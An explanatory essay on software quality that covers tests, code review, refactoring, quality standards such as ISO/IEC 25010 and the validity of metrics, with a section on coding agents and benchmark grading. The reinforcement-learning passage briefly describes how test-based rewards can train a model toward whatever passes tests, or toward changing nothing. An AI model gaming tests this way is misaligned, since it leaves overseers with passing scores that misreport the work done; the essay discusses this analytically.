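# Goodhart's law and software quality: how judgements of code depend on the evaluator's criteria

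## How software is written, tested and reviewed

A program is a set of written instructions that a computer carries out, and software quality means how good a program is. One person may call a program good because it does what she asked for, another because it is easy to change, and others because customers like it or because it scores well on some measure. The standard an evaluator uses to judge a program is called a criterion, and the same program can do well by one criterion and badly by another. Measures have a further problem, known as Goodhart's law. When people work hard to raise a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they chose it to track. Both points apply to code written by AI systems, which developers train and compare largely by automatic scores.

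### From request to release

Suppose the owner of a web shop wants to encourage large orders and asks for "10 percent off when you spend 100 euros". The shop's programmers keep their code in a repository. GitHub, a widely used service for storing and sharing code, likens a repository to a folder that holds all of a project's files and the history of every change to them. The owner's request becomes an issue in the repository, which is GitHub's term for a suggested improvement, a task or a question about the project.

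The wish is too vague to program. It leaves open whether the delivery charge counts towards the 100 euros and whether an order of exactly 100 euros qualifies. Someone has to decide, and the decisions make up the specification, a statement of what the program must do. The owner decides that if the goods in the basket cost 100 euros or more before delivery, the customer pays 10 percent less for the goods and the full price for delivery. Nobody thinks to mention customers who already have a voucher.

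A programmer now writes the code on a branch, a parallel version of the project that she can edit without affecting the live shop. She also writes automated tests for the new rule. An automated test is a small piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter on testing at Google, Bender gives a simple example in which the test has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. For the discount rule, three tests might look like this.

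| Goods in basket | Delivery | Total the customer should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99 euros | 5 euros | 104.99 euros |
| 100 euros | 5 euros | 95 euros |
| 200 euros | free | 180 euros |

The first two rows are on either side of the threshold because mistakes are likely there. If a programmer wrote "more than 100" where the specification has "100 or more", the code would fail the second test and pass the other two.

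A project gathers hundreds or thousands of such tests, called a test suite. A computer can run the whole suite every time the code changes, so the old tests check that existing features (gift cards, say) still work while the new ones check what the programmer has just added. Bender gives the example of the Google Web Server, the program that serves Google's search results. At one point in the mid-2000s, engineers had to undo more than 80 percent of its releases because of bugs that affected users. The project's technical lead then required tests with every new change, and within a year the number of emergency releases fell by half, even though engineers were making more changes than ever. This is a company's account of its own project, with no comparison group, and other things may have improved in the same year. It still gives a fair idea of why programmers trust tests, although a suite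 covers only the cases that somebody thought of, and nobody at the web shop thought of vouchers.

Once the tests pass on her machine, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes on her branch to the main version of the code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request contains her description of the change, the lines she added and removed, the results of the automated checks and a discussion in which colleagues can comment on single lines. A maintainer, who manages the repository, reads the pull request and decides whether to accept it.

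Reviewers look for different things depending on their role. At Google, a second engineer reviews nearly every change, and each change needs three approvals, though one person often gives all of them. A colleague confirms that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. An owner of that part of the code considers whether the change belongs there and whether it will be hard to maintain. Someone with special training in the programming language checks that the code follows the agreed style. Google considers catching errors a less important purpose of review than making sure people can still understand the code as time passes and the codebase grows, because people read code many more times than they write it.

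Google also has a rule that reviewers should propose a different approach only if it would be easier to understand or work better, not out of personal opinion. The rule depends on reviewers being able to tell an improvement from a preference, and much of the debate about software quality is over how well they can do this.

In the web shop, the maintainer asks the programmer to give one part of the new code a clearer name. She changes it, and he approves the pull request and merges it, which makes her changes part of the main version. The shop then puts out a release, a version packaged for use, and the next customer with 100 euros' worth of goods pays 90.

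### Two programs with the same behaviour

The maintainer had reason to read the code even though every test had passed, because very different code can produce the same prices. The shop shows the price on the basket page, at the checkout, in the confirmation email and on the invoice. Here are two ways to write the rule, in plain language.

> Version A. Record that the discount starts at 100 euros and that it is 10 percent. To price the goods, add up the items and take off the discount if the sum reaches the starting amount. Use this one rule on the basket page, at the checkout, in the email and on the invoice.

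> Version B. On the basket page, add up the items; if the sum is 100 or more, multiply it by 0.9. At the checkout, add up the items; if the sum is 100 or more, multiply it by 0.9. In the email, do the same again. On the invoice, do the same again.

Both versions charge customers the same amount and pass all three tests in the table. Tests normally check the code's results rather than how it produces them. *Anatomy of a test*, a page in the manual for the Python testing tool pytest, describes a test as a look at the result of some behaviour, and treats what a system did as more important than how it did it.

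The difference matters when the owner lowers the threshold to 80 euros. A programmer has to change one number in version A, but find and change four in version B, and if she misses the last one, the shop sends out invoices that don't match what customers paid at the checkout. She could have avoided this risk by rewriting B as A beforehand. Programmers call such a rewrite refactoring, which Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and cheaper to modify without changing its observable behaviour.

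Fowler's definition depends on the distinction between correctness and design quality. Correctness is agreement between a program's behaviour and its specification, and A and B are equally correct. Design quality is how well the program's internal structure supports understanding and later change, and A is better designed. How much this difference matters depends on the shop's plans. If the discount runs for one weekend and then disappears, version B's weaker design may never cause any problems.

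### Coding agents and how benchmarks grade them

The programmer in this story could be a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to finish a task. Its core is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or run a test by itself, so an ordinary program around it does those things. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request and some instructions. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a final message for the user.

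Given the discount request, an agent might search the repository for the code that calculates the shop's prices, edit it and run the tests. Perhaps the 95-euro test fails because the new code also discounts the delivery charge. The model receives the failure message, its next edit fixes the mistake, the tests pass, and the agent reports that it has finished. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the user can then ask for revisions or open a pull request with the result. OpenAI said at the time that people still had to review all agent-written code before using it.

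Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed grading method. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks released in August 2024, became a standard benchmark for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a cleaned-up version of an earlier collection. Each task is based on a real issue from one of twelve public Python projects and the pull request that resolved it. Most of the tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87 percent are bug fixes and that, by the estimates of the programmers who screened the set, an experienced engineer could finish around 90 percent in under an hour. A new discount rule would be about the same size as these tasks, but unusual among them because it is a feature request.

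If the web shop's change became such a task, the agent would receive the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the change. It would not see the reference solution (the human programmer's original change) or the hidden tests (the tests used for grading). When the agent has finished, the grader applies the agent's edits to the repository and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group, such as the 100-euro row of the table, failed before the original change and must now pass. Tests in the second group passed before the change and must still pass. The gift card tests are in the second group, and so is the 99.99-euro row, because the shop already charged 104.99 euros for that order before it had a discount. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

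Nobody reads the code in this procedure, so versions A and B would earn the same mark. The tests also reflect decisions that the agent may have had no way of knowing. The owner's original wording didn't say whether the discount covered the delivery charge, so an agent that took 10 percent off the whole bill would get 94.50 euros, but the hidden test expects 95. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to set a standard that any good solution could meet. Partly because of faults like this, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, as it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation after an audit led it to estimate that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench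 Pro's tasks were broken.

### Training by reward

Graders of this kind also help train the agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the standard method for coding agents gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final code passes every hidden test and 0 if it fails any. Over many tasks, the model gets better at producing whatever passes the tests, which is usually a working solution but could be something else.

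When Xu and colleagues applied the recipe to a fairly small open model, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 26.0 to 34.6 percent. Hidden tests also produced these results, so the scores don't show whether the model had learned to write code like version A or version B.

Small changes to a grader can have large effects. Xu and colleagues tried rewarding the fraction of tests that an attempt passes, which seems less harsh than all-or-nothing marking, but the model's scores collapsed early in training. One cause they propose is that most tests in a repository check things that already work. If the web shop had 95 old tests that already passed and 5 new ones for the discount, an agent that changed nothing would get 95 percent of the reward, while one that attempted the discount would risk losing some of it by breaking something else. This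 kind of training therefore gives a model an incentive to change nothing.

Developers can train coding models to do more than pass tests. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, gives a passing test suite as one example of an outcome that training can aim at, but it also covers reward models, which developers train to reflect human preferences. OpenAI reports that it trained the first Codex model to match human style and the preferences people show in pull requests, as well as to run tests until they pass. To train a model for style, somebody has to turn "good style" into a score, and the model will then get better at earning that score.

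Can anyone measure a program's quality objectively, or does the verdict always depend on who is judging and what they want from the program? How does correctness differ from design quality when two versions of a program pass the same tests? When do the measures people apply to AI-written code mislead them?

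## What software quality means, and to whom

People who write about software have borrowed much of a long argument among economists and manufacturers about what "quality" means. In *What Does "Product Quality" Really Mean?*, Garvin (1984) reviewed how philosophers, economists, marketing scholars and specialists in factory operations had defined product quality. He found five approaches, and noted that people in all four disciplines had struggled with whether quality is objective or subjective. Barbara Kitchenham and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger applied the five approaches to software in 1996.

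### Five views and their evidence

On the transcendental view, quality is an ideal that people strive towards and can recognise, but may never reach or define. The only evidence of it is the judgement of someone with experience. If a senior programmer finds version A of the web shop's discount code excellent and an equally senior colleague is unimpressed, neither can offer the other any further evidence.

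The user view is more concrete. A program is good if it suits particular people doing a particular job, and its code matters only through its effects on them. An evaluator would therefore watch customers at the checkout, time them, count the baskets they abandon and read their complaints.

In the manufacturing view, quality is conformance to a specification and a stated process. The evaluator uses the specification, test results, defect counts and review records to check whether the developers built what they said they would, in the way they said they would. Kitchenham and Pfleeger saw little evidence that following a standard process guarantees a good product. They also reported that critics suspected it guarantees only uniform products.

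Someone who takes the product view measures properties that a program has whether or not anyone is running it, such as how much of its code is repeated. Much of the appeal is that software tools can do this automatically. *Practical Consequences of Quality Views in Assessing Software Quality* (2023) works through a fictional case of a company that runs SonarQube, a popular code-checking tool, on all its projects and wants to know how far to trust the results. The paper concludes that the tool consistently measures how the source code is written. It cannot assess the program's architecture, its behaviour while it runs or its users' satisfaction, so a good score supports a claim only about the source code.

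The value-based view weighs what a program does for people against what it costs them. The evidence includes its price, the price of the alternatives and what customers are willing to pay. A slightly slow checkout at a tenth of a rival's price might be judged best on this view, though no user or tester would rank it first.

These views can lead evaluators to treat the same observation differently. Suppose the discount code charges the full price for delivery, as specified, and many customers complain because they thought the discount covered the whole bill. On the user view, the complaints count heavily against the program, but on the manufacturing view they don't count against it at all, because it does what the owner decided it should do.

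### Crosby, Juran and Weinberg

The quality consultant Philip Crosby rejected this variety of definitions. When a trade magazine invited readers to send in their own definitions of quality, Crosby, in *Define Quality?*, asked whether an accounting magazine would do the same for accounting. He argued that people who have to produce quality need a definition they can manage and measure, and that they can do neither with "goodness". His own definition was "conformance to requirements". In an interview, IndustryWeek's *Philip Crosby*, he added that somebody must think the requirements out carefully. According to UMass Lowell's *Philip B. Crosby*, a summary of one of his books, that is management's job. Crosby's definition makes the product easier to inspect, but it leaves the hard decisions to whoever writes the requirements.

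Crosby famously claimed that quality is free. Nicholls (1992), in *Is quality free?*, objected that "quality" can also mean superior quality, which is not free. The two could have disagreed about the slogan even if they agreed on every cost figure, because the objection concerns what "quality" means.

*Real Quality For Real Engineers* (McConnell, 2002) reports that Joseph Juran, another authority on manufacturing, defined quality as fitness for use. His definition differs from Crosby's in the case of the web shop's forgotten vouchers. Nobody specified what should happen when a customer with a voucher also qualifies for the discount, so a program that grants both reductions breaks no written requirement. But if the shop loses money on such orders, the program is unfit for the owner's use. McConnell, who writes about software engineering, addresses this difference by also counting requirements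 that customers assume but nobody writes down. This is sensible, but it loses the main attraction of Crosby's definition, that anyone could look up the standard. An evaluator now has to decide whose unwritten assumptions to count.

In *Agile and Definition of Quality*, the software consultant Gerald Weinberg (2012) defines quality as "value to some person", where value means what people will pay or do to have their requirements met. He gives the example of his niece, whose first book came out with passages missing because of a bug in her word processor, CozyWrite. The maker was a client of his, and its project manager told him that the bug was rare. The manager said that probably fewer than ten of the more than 100,000 customers had written anything as long as a book in a single file, and that a repair might well introduce a worse bug affecting hundreds or thousands of people. Weinberg had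 to agree as the company's consultant but couldn't as an uncle. He concluded that every statement about quality is implicitly about some person, and that Crosby's definition ought therefore to read "meeting some person's requirements".

The manager's defence is weaker than Weinberg allows. The company advertised that CozyWrite could handle book-sized projects, a point Weinberg raised with the manager and then dropped. The company had therefore stated a requirement and failed to meet it. By Crosby's definition, the program fell short no matter who judged it, including the many thousands of customers who never noticed.

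A reader's comment under the essay describes a case that is a poor fit for Weinberg's definition of quality as "value to some person". A trading firm needed a program to price a certain product for about two weeks. Its program crashed on about half of its runs, and the programmer's advice was to just run it again. When it worked, its answers seemed reliable. The traders needed those answers, and nobody would have asked the programmer to spend time on a repair, but nobody at the firm would have called the program high quality. They seem to have judged quality by how programs in general ought to behave, a standard that Weinberg's definition misses because it covers only the program's usefulness to them.

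### The list in ISO/IEC 25010

Organisations that buy, build and inspect software need more than a one-line definition of quality, and the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 gives them a shared list of what quality includes. The 2023 edition, which India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), divides product quality into nine characteristics.

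| Characteristic | Roughly, the product's ability to |
|---|---|
| Functional suitability | do what its intended users need |
| Performance efficiency | work fast enough without wasting resources |
| Compatibility | share information and surroundings with other products |
| Interaction capability | let people operate it and complete their tasks |
| Reliability | keep working without interruptions and failures |
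| Security | protect data and withstand attacks |
| Maintainability | let its maintainers change it efficiently |
| Flexibility | adapt to new requirements, uses or surroundings |
| Safety | avoid endangering life, health, property or the environment |

The standard splits these into 40 subcharacteristics. Confidentiality, for example, belongs to security and means that only authorised people can access the data.

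Many of the definitions can't be applied until the evaluator fills in details, such as who the users or maintainers are. A product has learnability if specified users can learn specified functions within a specified time, and it has maintainability if its *intended* maintainers can modify it effectively and efficiently. A program may be easy to change for the two people who wrote it, who need only an hour, but baffling to everyone else. That counts against its maintainability only if the company intends someone else to maintain it.

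The standard also leaves evaluators to decide how much each characteristic matters, with no weights or formula for an overall mark. The priorities depend on the context of use, which covers the types of user, their goals, their working situation and the technical environment. An annex suggests questions to ask on behalf of different groups, such as how reliable the system needs to be for people who use it, maintain it or only receive its output. A universal ranking would be hard to defend because, as McConnell points out, trying to maximise some characteristics invariably conflicts with maximising others, and different projects need different compromises.

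Even the list of attributes is open to dispute, because choosing them requires a judgement about what matters. arc42, a project that offers guidance on software architecture, compares nine quality models dating from 1976 to 2022, which contain between 6 and 39 attributes. The 1976 model included the legibility of code, and arc42 complains that the later ISO lists dropped it. Safety became a main characteristic in ISO/IEC 25010 only in the 2023 edition.

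### One program, five verdicts

Suppose the web shop uses a program that creates its invoices and puts each one on a web page for the customer to read. Five people with different jobs examine the same version of the program.

| Who is judging | What they find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk who uses the program | One click produces a correct invoice in two seconds | Good |
| The operator who keeps it running | It stops about once a week, usually at night, and he has to restart it by hand | Poor |
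| A security auditor | Anyone who changes the number at the end of an invoice's web address sees another customer's invoice | Unacceptable |
| A buyer from another shop | It costs 300 euros a year, and the only rival with the same functions costs 4,000 | Good value |
| The next programmer | Each tax rate appears in one place, the names are clear and the tests cover most of the code | Good |

Each person judges the program by different criteria. The clerk works during the day and has never seen it stop, but the operator has to get up at night when it does. Strangers have rarely seen other people's invoices, but the auditor counts even one customer's address in the wrong hands as a failure. The buyer compares the program with what else she could get for her money. The next programmer wants to know how hard the next change will be, a concern that the computer scientist David Parnas made central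 to program design in the 1970s.

Four of the verdicts correspond to characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010. The clerk judges functional suitability and interaction capability, the operator judges reliability, the auditor judges security, and the programmer judges maintainability. Price, the buyer's main concern, is not on the list. The Bureau of Indian Standards text classes price as an "assigned" property, because the seller can change it without changing the software, and so excludes it from quality. On the value-based view, this exclusion is a mistake, because the buyer would change her verdict if the seller raised the price to 5,000 euros, even if the code stayed the same.

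None of the five has made a factual error, and each could confirm what the others found. They could even help one another, because a program that is easy to change may also be cheap to make secure. But to reach an overall verdict, someone has to decide how much a leaked address weighs against a quick click or a low price. Weinberg considers measuring a product's quality for each person affected and adding up the results, but remarks that no project ever does this. In practice, somebody first decides whose opinion will count.

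### The argument for dependence on criteria

The example suggests a general argument.

1. To call a program good is to say that it meets some standard.
2. Standards for programs come from purposes.
3. The people concerned with a program have different purposes.
4. Nothing in the code selects one of these purposes as the right one.
5. Therefore, whether a program is good depends on the criterion that the evaluator applies.

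In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach argued for something close to premise 1. He concluded that nothing is just good or bad. It can only be a good or bad so-and-so, and the standard depends on what kind of thing it is. "Good" is like "big" in this respect, since a big flea is not a big animal. "Red" is different. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, they can work out together that it is a red car. They couldn't find out that it is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car.

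Critics have replied that a person can call a nuclear missile bad, even evil, while admitting that it is an excellent missile. One could say the same of ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. Perhaps calling these things bad applies a moral standard. That would be consistent with premise 1 but cast doubt on premise 2, because moral standards may not come from anybody's purposes. It seems best to limit the argument to how good a program is as a program, not whether the world would be better off without it.

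Elegance is another difficulty for premise 2. Weinberg lists "elegant coding" as quality to developers who want their peers' approval and to professors who enjoy elegance. One reader found the line about peers disparaging and suggested replacing those developers with future ones who will have to return to the code. That version gives elegance a purpose, and much of what programmers praise as elegant probably has one. But someone may love a neat solution without thinking about who will maintain it. Calling her enjoyment a "purpose" would make the premise trivially true, so it is better to admit an exception. The conclusion still holds, because the operator has no reason to adopt her standard and may reach a different verdict by his own.

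Experienced programmers often agree about code, but they usually also share a purpose, because they expect to maintain the code for years. Most would surely prefer version A of the discount rule, which states the threshold once, to version B, which repeats it four times. Someone who knows that the discount ends on Sunday may not care. Agreement among people with the same purpose is evidence that they can apply a criterion consistently, but not that everyone else should use it, so it does not count against premise 3. The premise does need a limit, because all five people in the invoicing example want the totals to be right.

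Premise 4 is the most open to attack, and Geach's view conflicts with it. He held that once we know what an A is, what counts as a good A does not depend on people's tastes. For example, someone who doesn't know that a hygrometer is an instrument for measuring humidity doesn't really know what "a good hygrometer" means. Programs are also made for a purpose, so one could argue that a program's intended function settles the standard for judging it.

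Whether "good" has a clear standard depends largely on the noun it describes. Geach thought that "thing" and "event" were too empty to supply one. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, but Geach considered it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad event. "Program" is only slightly more informative than "thing", since it covers both card games and pacemaker software. "Invoicing program" is closer to "hygrometer" because it specifies a purpose. The objection is right to the extent that an invoicing program that adds up totals wrongly is a bad one, whatever anybody's tastes.

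However, the function settles only part of the question. The clerk, the operator and the auditor agree that the program exists to produce invoices, but they still disagree about its quality because its purpose does not determine how much a crash at night matters. People can disagree about hygrometers too, since a museum may want the most accurate one available and a hiker may want one that fits in a pocket.

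The maker's intention is also not in the code. A teacher could write the same invoicing program, line for line, as an exercise in finding security holes, and the leak that alarmed the auditor would then be the point of the program. An evaluator has to learn the intended function from a source outside the code, such as a specification, an advertisement or the maker.

The hardest case for the conclusion is a program that loses to a rival on every criterion. Imagine a second invoicing program that is slower for the clerk, stops twice as often, exposes the whole customer list, costs more and is harder to change. All five people prefer the first program, and nobody has to choose between their purposes. This holds generally. Suppose that program P does at least as well as program Q by every criterion under consideration, and better by at least one. If an evaluator scores the programs on each criterion,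 multiplies each score by a positive weight and adds up the results, P's lead over Q is the sum of the terms wᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and pᵢ and qᵢ are the two scores. No term is negative and at least one is positive, so P wins whatever the weights are. (Whether anyone can produce trustworthy scores of this kind is a separate problem.)

The conclusion is therefore too broad as stated. The evaluator's choice of criterion matters only when the relevant criteria favour different programs. They probably usually do among programs that people seriously consider, because few people would bother with one that was worse in every way. A longer list of criteria also makes it more likely that the weaker program is better on at least one of them. Version B of the discount code, for example, is the worse design but might have been quicker to write.

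### Relative, arbitrary and mere opinion

A judgement of software quality can depend on the evaluator's criteria without being a matter of taste. In *Quality Manifesto*, Gilb (2008) places quality "in the eye of the beholder" but also wants engineers to specify every important quality on a numerical scale. One of his examples sets a goal of 5 minutes for a top manager to learn how to get a report and 1 hour for an offshore clerk to learn how to create an account. Engineers can test whether a program meets the first goal by timing managers as they learn. Whether 5 minutes is short enough depends on what the managers need, and Gilb accepts that the same objective level of quality may be great for some people and terrible for others.

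A verdict is relative to a criterion if it could change when the evaluator switches to another one. It is mere opinion if no discovery could show it to be mistaken. The auditor's verdict is relative but not mere opinion, because she would have been wrong by her own criterion if the invoice she saw had turned out to be a harmless sample with an invented address. People can also apply a criterion without sharing the concern behind it. Geach remarks that someone who understands cricket but cares nothing for it can describe what makes a good batting wicket. Likewise, the buyer, who is mainly interested in the price, can check the web addresses and confirm that the auditor is right. The transcendental view has the most trouble excluding mere opinion, because its only test is the expert's own reaction.

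*Practical Consequences of Quality Views in Assessing Software Quality* recommends that anyone who presents a quality assessment state which quality model and view they used. Without that information, readers cannot tell what finding would prove the assessment wrong.

A criterion is arbitrary if there is no good reason to use it. Ranking invoicing programs by how often the letter "e" appears in their code would be objective, because everyone who counted correctly would get the same result. It would also be arbitrary, because nobody who uses, runs, buys or maintains the programs cares about the number. The auditor's criterion is not arbitrary, because customers gave the shop their addresses to receive their orders, and strangers could use that information to harm them. People can argue about such reasons by asking whether a criterion serves its claimed purpose, whether the company promised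 to meet it, and who suffers if the program fails to meet it.

Weinberg is more pessimistic. He believes that people generally decide whose opinion matters based on emotion, often without noticing that they are deciding. His own story only partly supports him. The project manager did dismiss the niece's interests without hearing her side. But he also gave reasons for leaving the bug alone, and someone could have checked them by finding out how many customers wrote book-length files and how risky the repair was. If the repair was safe, the manager made the wrong decision even by his own criterion of doing what was best for most of his customers.

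## Whether quality can be measured objectively

When people disagree about whether a program is good, someone usually suggests measuring it, because numbers seem more objective than opinions. A measurement can be objective in at least three senses. It is repeatable if anyone who applies the rule gets the same number. It is valid if the number tracks the real attribute of the program that it is meant to measure. The choice of attribute is independent of the evaluator if everyone has reason to care about that attribute, whatever they want from the program.

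A metric can be repeatable without having either of the other properties. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, imagine a teacher who grades students by how close they sit to the lectern. Two people with a tape measure would agree on every grade, but the grades would not measure what the students learned, and nobody except this teacher would have a reason to care about them. Similarly, everyone who looks up how many GitHub users have starred a project gets the same number, but Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Software Metrology*, warn that using stars to measure quality confuses quality with popularity. Code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute, is also easy to compute, but it can be high even when the tests check very little.

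Even repeatability requires a precisely defined metric. Many programs consist of classes, which are units of code that bundle data with the procedures that use it, called methods. A popular metric, weighted methods per class, sums a weight for each method in a class, but its inventors left the choice of weights open. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, weighted each method by its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Other researchers gave every method a weight of 1 and used the same name for the metric. A class with five methods, each with a complexity of 8, scores 40 by the first version and 5 by the second.

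### What makes a number a measurement

On the loosest definition, measurement is assigning numbers to things according to a rule, so a teacher who numbers students by where they sit is measuring them. Kaner and Bond also require that the rule come from a model or theory and that the numbers describe an attribute of the thing.

The type of scale also affects what we can conclude from the numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like a ranking of testers from worst to best. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the attribute, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one plank is twice as long as another.

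Bug counts show how easily people mistake one scale for another. Some companies award bonuses to testers who find many bugs. Kaner and Bond imagine four testers who found 1, 51, 950 and 1,000 bugs. If the count measured the testers' quality on an interval scale, the fourth would be better than the third by exactly as much as the second is better than the first, since both gaps are 50 bugs, and that is hard to believe. The count may not even put testers in the right order, because someone who checks a part of the program that has no bugs will find none, however good she is. The number is fine as a count of bugs but becomes a problem when a manager treats it as a measure of the tester.

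This problem is called construct validity. A construct is a concept that cannot be measured directly, such as maintainability, so researchers represent it by indicators they can measure. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (Sjøberg and Bergersen, 2023) describes three ways validity can fail. The definition of the concept may be unclear or depart from the usual understanding. The indicators may be too narrow, as when someone judges maintainability by code length alone. Or they may misrepresent the concept systematically, for example because all the data come from programmers' self-reports. The idea seems difficult even for specialists. Sjøberg and Bergersen examined 83 articles that discussed construct validity, from five leading software engineering journals. Only 36 defined it, and 24 of those did not follow their own definition.

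A stricter test is the representation condition, which requires numbers to put things in the same order as direct comparison does. Tempero and Ralph (2026), in *Making Software Metrics Useful*, explain it with a wooden board that has to fit a gap in a floor. A carpenter can lay the board over the gap and mark where to cut, without measuring anything. If she uses a tape measure instead, she should end up cutting in the same place.

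### Cyclomatic complexity and the order of two functions

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is a good metric to test this on because it is still widely used and its name suggests a broad measure of complexity. As a rule of thumb, it equals the number of decision points in a piece of code plus one. Here are plain-language descriptions of two functions that the web shop might need.

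> Function C. If the country is Austria, the delivery charge is 6 euros. If it is Belgium, the charge is 5 euros. If it is Croatia, the charge is 8 euros. (The list continues in the same way for nine more countries.)

> If the basket has reached 100 euros, Function D takes off 10 percent and then checks whether the customer has a voucher. If so, it subtracts the voucher and checks the basket again. If the basket is now below 100 euros, it puts the 10 percent back.

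Function C has twelve decisions and scores 13, while Function D has three and scores 4. But a reader can check each line of C without thinking about the others, whereas every condition in D concerns a total that an earlier step may have changed. For a basket of 120 euros and a voucher for 15, the discount reduces the total to 108 euros and the voucher reduces it to 93, so the code adds 12 euros back. The total is now 105 euros, above the threshold again, and the reader has to work out whether the owner wanted that.

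Most programmers would probably find C easier to follow. If they are right, cyclomatic complexity puts the two functions in the wrong order and fails the representation condition as a measure of complexity. Tempero and Ralph think such pairs are easy to find. The metric does satisfy the condition as a measure of a narrower attribute, the number of independent paths. Writing a test for each path takes more work for C.

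This standard is arguably too strict. A metric that gets some pairs wrong can still be right most of the time, and Tempero and Ralph accept that cyclomatic complexity correlates with complexity. Such a metric may be enough for a team that only wants to know which of its 5,000 functions to look at first. But rejecting a particular function because its score is 13 would be a mistake.

More fundamentally, the condition depends on being able to compare things directly. The board either fits the gap or doesn't, but "easier to follow" is a reader's judgement, and whoever wrote function D yesterday may find it clear. If competent readers disagree about the order, there is no single order for the numbers to match. El Emam (2000), in *A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics*, concluded that validation is not a purely objective exercise, because software engineers must first agree on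 what properties an attribute such as coupling has. He still expected rigorous standards to make validation results repeatable.

### Mean time to failure, word by word

Standard 1061 from the engineering association IEEE tells evaluators to use only validated metrics and sets out how to validate them. For example, a metric should rise and fall with the attribute it is meant to measure. To check this, an evaluator must already have numbers for the attribute. The standard gets them from "direct" metrics, which do not depend on a measure of any other attribute and which it presumes to be valid. Its example is mean time to failure, a direct metric of reliability.

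Kaner and Bond examine this phrase one word at a time. The "mean" hides differences between users. A word processor might fail rarely for a professional secretary but often for an occasional typist who uses it in odd ways, and the average describes neither person's experience. New users may also have more failures until they learn what to avoid, so the figure depends partly on how long people have had the program.

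"Time" could mean calendar time or time in use. If a program fails every two weeks, someone who runs it for 10 minutes a day gets 140 minutes of use between failures, while someone who runs it day and night gets 336 hours. People who always do the same few things with a program will also meet fewer new failures than people who keep trying something different.

Even the "to" in "time to failure" is ambiguous, because the time to the first failure and the time between failures can differ greatly for a program that works well once its users know its quirks.

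The hardest word to define is "failure". It might cover a crash, lost data, an insulting error message, or a missing comma in a help text. An evaluator could count only departures from the specification, but Kaner and Bond describe a case that this definition would miss. In a 1981 word processor called Gutenberg, "LS" scrolled through the text by sentences and "DL" deleted a line, so some users typed "DS" to delete a sentence. It deleted the whole screen, which could contain equations that had taken hours to lay out, and users could not undo it. The designers had intended the command to work this way and the manual described it, so it did not depart from the specification.

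Kaner and Bond conclude that many software metrics, perhaps all, are indirect in this way, because people design, test and use software and bring other variables with them. They accept that an evaluator can hold those variables constant by fixing the users, the tasks and the definition of failure, but point out that this is very different from claiming that the number depends on the program's reliability alone. The number then measures the program's reliability for those users, doing those tasks, by that definition.

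A measurement can be useful even when other things affect it. A person's weight on the bathroom scales depends on her clothes and on what she had for lunch, but doctors know roughly how much these matter. Software engineers often don't know how much the mix of users affects their measurements. Kaner and Bond conclude that every metric needs validation, including the ones that look too obvious to need any, but not that measurement is hopeless. This leaves evaluators without the kind of metric that the IEEE standard relied on, which they could trust without checking and use to check the rest.

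### One hidden attribute or several separate ones

Tempero and Ralph respond to the same difficulty by borrowing from psychology. A personality trait is a latent variable, meaning that it is real and affects what people observe but can't be observed directly. Psychologists therefore ask many questions and use statistics to estimate the trait from the pattern of answers. Tempero and Ralph think code quality is also a latent variable, and that researchers have wasted effort looking for the single best metric when they should have combined several.

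A model of complexity might use three indicators: cyclomatic complexity, depth of nesting and the intricacy of the conditions. If all three tend to be high in the same functions, a method such as factor analysis can estimate what they have in common, and the model uses that as its estimate of complexity. Function D would score low on one indicator and higher on the others, so the misleading 4 would distort the result less. In their view, a simple average would be inadequate because it ignores how the indicators are related.

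Kaner and Bond also want several measures. In discussing whether a project is ready for release, they list its features, documentation, preparations for customer support and remaining bugs, and they remark that companies would not need release meetings if one number were enough. They leave these dimensions separate for people to weigh, whereas Tempero and Ralph want to use the indicators to estimate an underlying attribute.

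The two papers also differ on letting measurement change a concept. Tempero and Ralph expect metrics and the understanding of code quality to develop together, and see this as progress. Kaner and Bond quote a warning that scientists who settle on a scale for something like intelligence usually alter the concept to fit the scale, and may lose insights that the everyday word contained.

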